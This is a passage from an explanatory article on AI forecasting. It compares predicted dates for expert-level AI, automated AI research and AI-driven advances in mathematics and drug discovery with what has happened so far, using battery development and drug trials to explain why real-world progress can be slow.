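Products that need no clinical trials can also take a decade. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at the University of Oxford showed that lithium cobalt oxide could serve as the positive electrode of a rechargeable battery. Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, combined it with a carbon electrode to make a safer working battery in the mid-1980s. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, 11 years after the Oxford result.

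AI could shorten the first part of such a project by suggesting which materials to try, such as the more than 500 possible lithium conductors that GNoME identified. But a good electrode material has to work with every other part of the battery, and a combination that performs well in its first week may slowly degrade.

Testing how long a battery lasts takes time. A battery that should last ten years with one charge a day has to survive 3,650 cycles of charging and discharging. At two hours per cycle, the test takes about ten months. Engineers can heat batteries to age them faster, but heat may also cause reactions that would never occur in normal use. A model trained on many earlier tests could predict a battery's lifespan from its first hundred cycles or so, though it would be less reliable for an entirely new chemistry.

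The factory then has to make the same battery millions of times. A researcher can assemble a test cell by hand from a few milligrams of material, but a factory coats kilometres of metal foil, and a speck of metal or an uneven patch can ruin a cell. If one cell in 10,000 had a dangerous flaw, about a third of electric cars with 4,000-cell battery packs would contain at least one flawed cell. A laboratory making 100 cells a week would need about two years to make 10,000, and would expect to see the flaw only once in that time. Engineers may therefore not discover the problem until they have built the production line.

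## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasters may be predicting when AI will outperform top experts at computer-based work, when it will do research on its own, or when science and health will visibly change. They can agree on one of these dates and differ by decades on another.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to outperform every expert at computer-based work in 2032, but disagree about when patients will get a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease. One predicts 2037 because she thinks the AI will need two years to find a good drug and will also find an early marker that cuts the trials to three years. The other predicts 2052 because he expects the first drug to fail after six years, then allows four years to find a better one and the usual ten for trials.

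Ajeya Cotra told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that seven of the ten people on her panel at a New York conference expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030. Yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about this, some of them switched to a much weaker definition of AGI and said we more or less had it already.

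Other disagreements remain even when forecasters define their terms carefully. Some people expect AGI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect the economy to grow by 1,000% a year or more at its peak. Cotra thinks the two camps start from different periods of history. The slow camp looks at the past century or so, when rich economies grew by about 2% a year and neither electricity nor the computer produced a visible jump. The fast camp looks at the past 10,000 years, over which growth has sped up a lot, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. The slow camp thinks its opponents are wrong because people always expect the latest technology to be different, while the fast camp thinks people always assume there will be bottlenecks without checking how much they would limit growth.

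### When will AI outperform the experts?

Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, said in the interview that AI would probably be better than any human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s. She expected such systems to control enough robots to make more of themselves within perhaps another year or two.

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project's December 2025 model forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the new model took into account.

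The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The automated coder is Cotra's parity applied to programming, so a company that had one might still work faster with its human engineers than without them.

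Kokotajlo changed two important assumptions. He now thinks METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about nine more doublings, or three years at the new rate. Under the old assumptions, reaching the automated coder threshold would have taken nearly five years. If the trend holds steady, the new threshold would be reached in early 2029. Kokotajlo's median is earlier, presumably because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

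The one-year requirement is a judgement, and he lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If Naam is right that horizons on real tasks are far shorter and growing more slowly, the calculation also starts from the wrong number.

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Together, the experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

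In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, the system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so the question isn't purely about the digital domain.

### When will AI do research on its own?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because this is a target, missing it would not necessarily mean the company had misjudged its chances.

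On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not be shocked if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that.

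METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before led many people to expect superhuman AI and rapid scientific breakthroughs sooner. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so his forecast was probably too low. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be 1.24 times, within Greenblatt's range.

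Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its AI research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work, estimates that Claude led under 1% of it in February 2026 and 26% in August, still under human supervision. A straight line through those two points passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% a year later, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% by early 2027. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. The last tasks left to humans may also be the ones that need the most judgement, where METR found current models weak.

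Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Naam, using OpenAI's internal tasks, thinks reality is falling further behind the scenario. All three could be right, because they are comparing different parts of the scenario with reality.

### What does the expert panel expect from science?

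The institute's panel is the best source of forecasts about scientific results. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected their views on science in August and September 2025, when 277 of them took part. These are the median answers:

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
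|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | Not asked | About 30% | Not asked |

The Millennium question is still open, although it may seem that AI settled it this autumn. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to declare a problem solved. Five mathematicians in the field would also have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI.

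Because of Clay's two-year wait, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, even if every proof is correct. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the institute interviewed, had noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. The Brier score, often used to grade forecasters, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If the answer is no, Mayland will score 0.0004 and the median expert 0.01. The forecasters who expected least from AI by 2027 will then get the best scores, even though AI did far more than most of them expected.

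Mayland gave a 40% chance of a yes by 2030, twice the panel's median of 20%. A yes by then now looks considerably more likely than 20%. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. This should help mathematicians understand and accept it. But the one Millennium prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the winning proof was published. If Masullo's draft, written without AI, is correct, the five mathematicians may also hesitate to say that the result needed AI.

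The forecast about papers measures how widely scientists use AI, not how fast science advances. Going from 3% of papers in 2022 to 30% in 2030 requires the share to grow by about 33% a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Although this is a different measure, it suggests that the panel's forecast is ambitious but not absurd.

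The experts disagree widely about what share of new-drug sales will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter expect at least half, and the least optimistic quarter expect 10% or less. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, with a median of 45%.

The 2030 figure depends mostly on drugs already in trials, because the clinical stage takes about ten years. Even a superhuman AI that arrived in 2028 could do little to change it, though drugs it discovered could be on sale by 2040. The near-term figures also depend on what counts as AI-discovered. If zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, counts, wins FDA approval in early 2027 and becomes popular, it alone could lift the share well above 5% before 2030. If it doesn't count, the share could stay at zero until rentosertib or a similar drug is approved.

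Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel also expects that rapid AI progress would raise life expectancy by ten years and lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can eradicate today. That rise in life expectancy is far less than the doubling of the human lifespan that Amodei expects.

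Panel results can be misread because panellists are sometimes asked what share of the panel will later agree with a statement, not the chance that it is true. If every panellist gives one scenario a 60% chance, they may all agree that it is the most likely, but they still give it only a 60% chance. The institute had to revise its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error involving a question of this kind.

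### Who underestimated AI?

Sceptics of AI's mathematical ability have the worst recent record. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 15 months later. Several of LEAP's more sceptical forecasters pointed out that AI solved under 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, and a year later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them.

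Even the developers were surprised. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude was using on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge released the proof three months later.

Demis Hassabis did much better. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI announced a solution about 20 months after he spoke. Many forecasters who gave high probabilities had relied on his statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk.

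Online forecasters fell in between. In November 2025, they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in a Metaculus question posted by isinlor (2020). Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median answer from only 17 forecasters was December 2035. This question is also still open, and the Riemann proof may never satisfy it because Alpöge chose the approach.

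The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Forecasters seem to have gone wrong by judging how hard a problem is for AI from how hard it is for people. Many LEAP forecasters reasoned from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. That record is a sensible starting point for predicting what human mathematicians will do, but it is weak evidence of what 10,000 agents with a proof checker can do. One expert also doubted that training could take AI beyond human mathematicians, because training requires problems for which correct answers can be rewarded. Lean, a proof checker, can supply that reward even when nobody knows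 the proof in advance.

AI may also be catching up with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models can't compete with them. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August. He works with a company that makes such agents, but the leaderboard is public. Even the agents' forecasts about 2040 can't be graded until 2040.

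### Who overestimated it?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one was right, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the four misses, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The list exaggerates how often people are too optimistic, because it collects the most attention-grabbing claims and those with the earliest deadlines are settled first. Still, the correct prediction was about a mathematics competition, and three of the four misses were about AI taking over people's work.

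Hinton made a typical mistake by treating a forecast of what AI could do as a forecast that it would replace radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a program that does it well still has to work with a hospital's equipment, satisfy regulators and earn doctors' trust.

Astral Codex Ten considers Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* remarkably accurate overall, though the blog's author worked with him on *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge. The essay erred in both directions. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game with a clear winner, in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda, which depended on what people chose to do with the technology, and it did not appear.

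In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. With 2026 almost over, present systems still fall short of his definition, mainly on judgement and long projects. But he also wrote that it could take much longer, so his forecast was only mildly wrong. His five-to-ten-year predictions about medicine can't be graded yet, because he counts from when powerful AI arrives.

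Forecasts about drugs have more clearly been too early. Business Today (2023) describes a survey of 250 pharmaceutical companies in which 20% of respondents thought that in under two years the FDA could approve the first drug fully discovered and developed by AI. It had approved none by October 2026. In the same survey, 62% expected an approval within five years, by September 2028. Zasocitinib might meet that forecast on a generous reading, but rentosertib will probably be too late. In Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*, Diogo Rau of the drug company Eli Lilly says an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030, a deadline rentosertib would meet by only a few months.

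In April 2025 Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease within the next decade or so. A drug approved in 2035 after a ten-year clinical stage would have entered trials in 2025. For him to be right, most of the cures would already have to be in trials, or the clinical stage would have to become several times shorter within the next few years.
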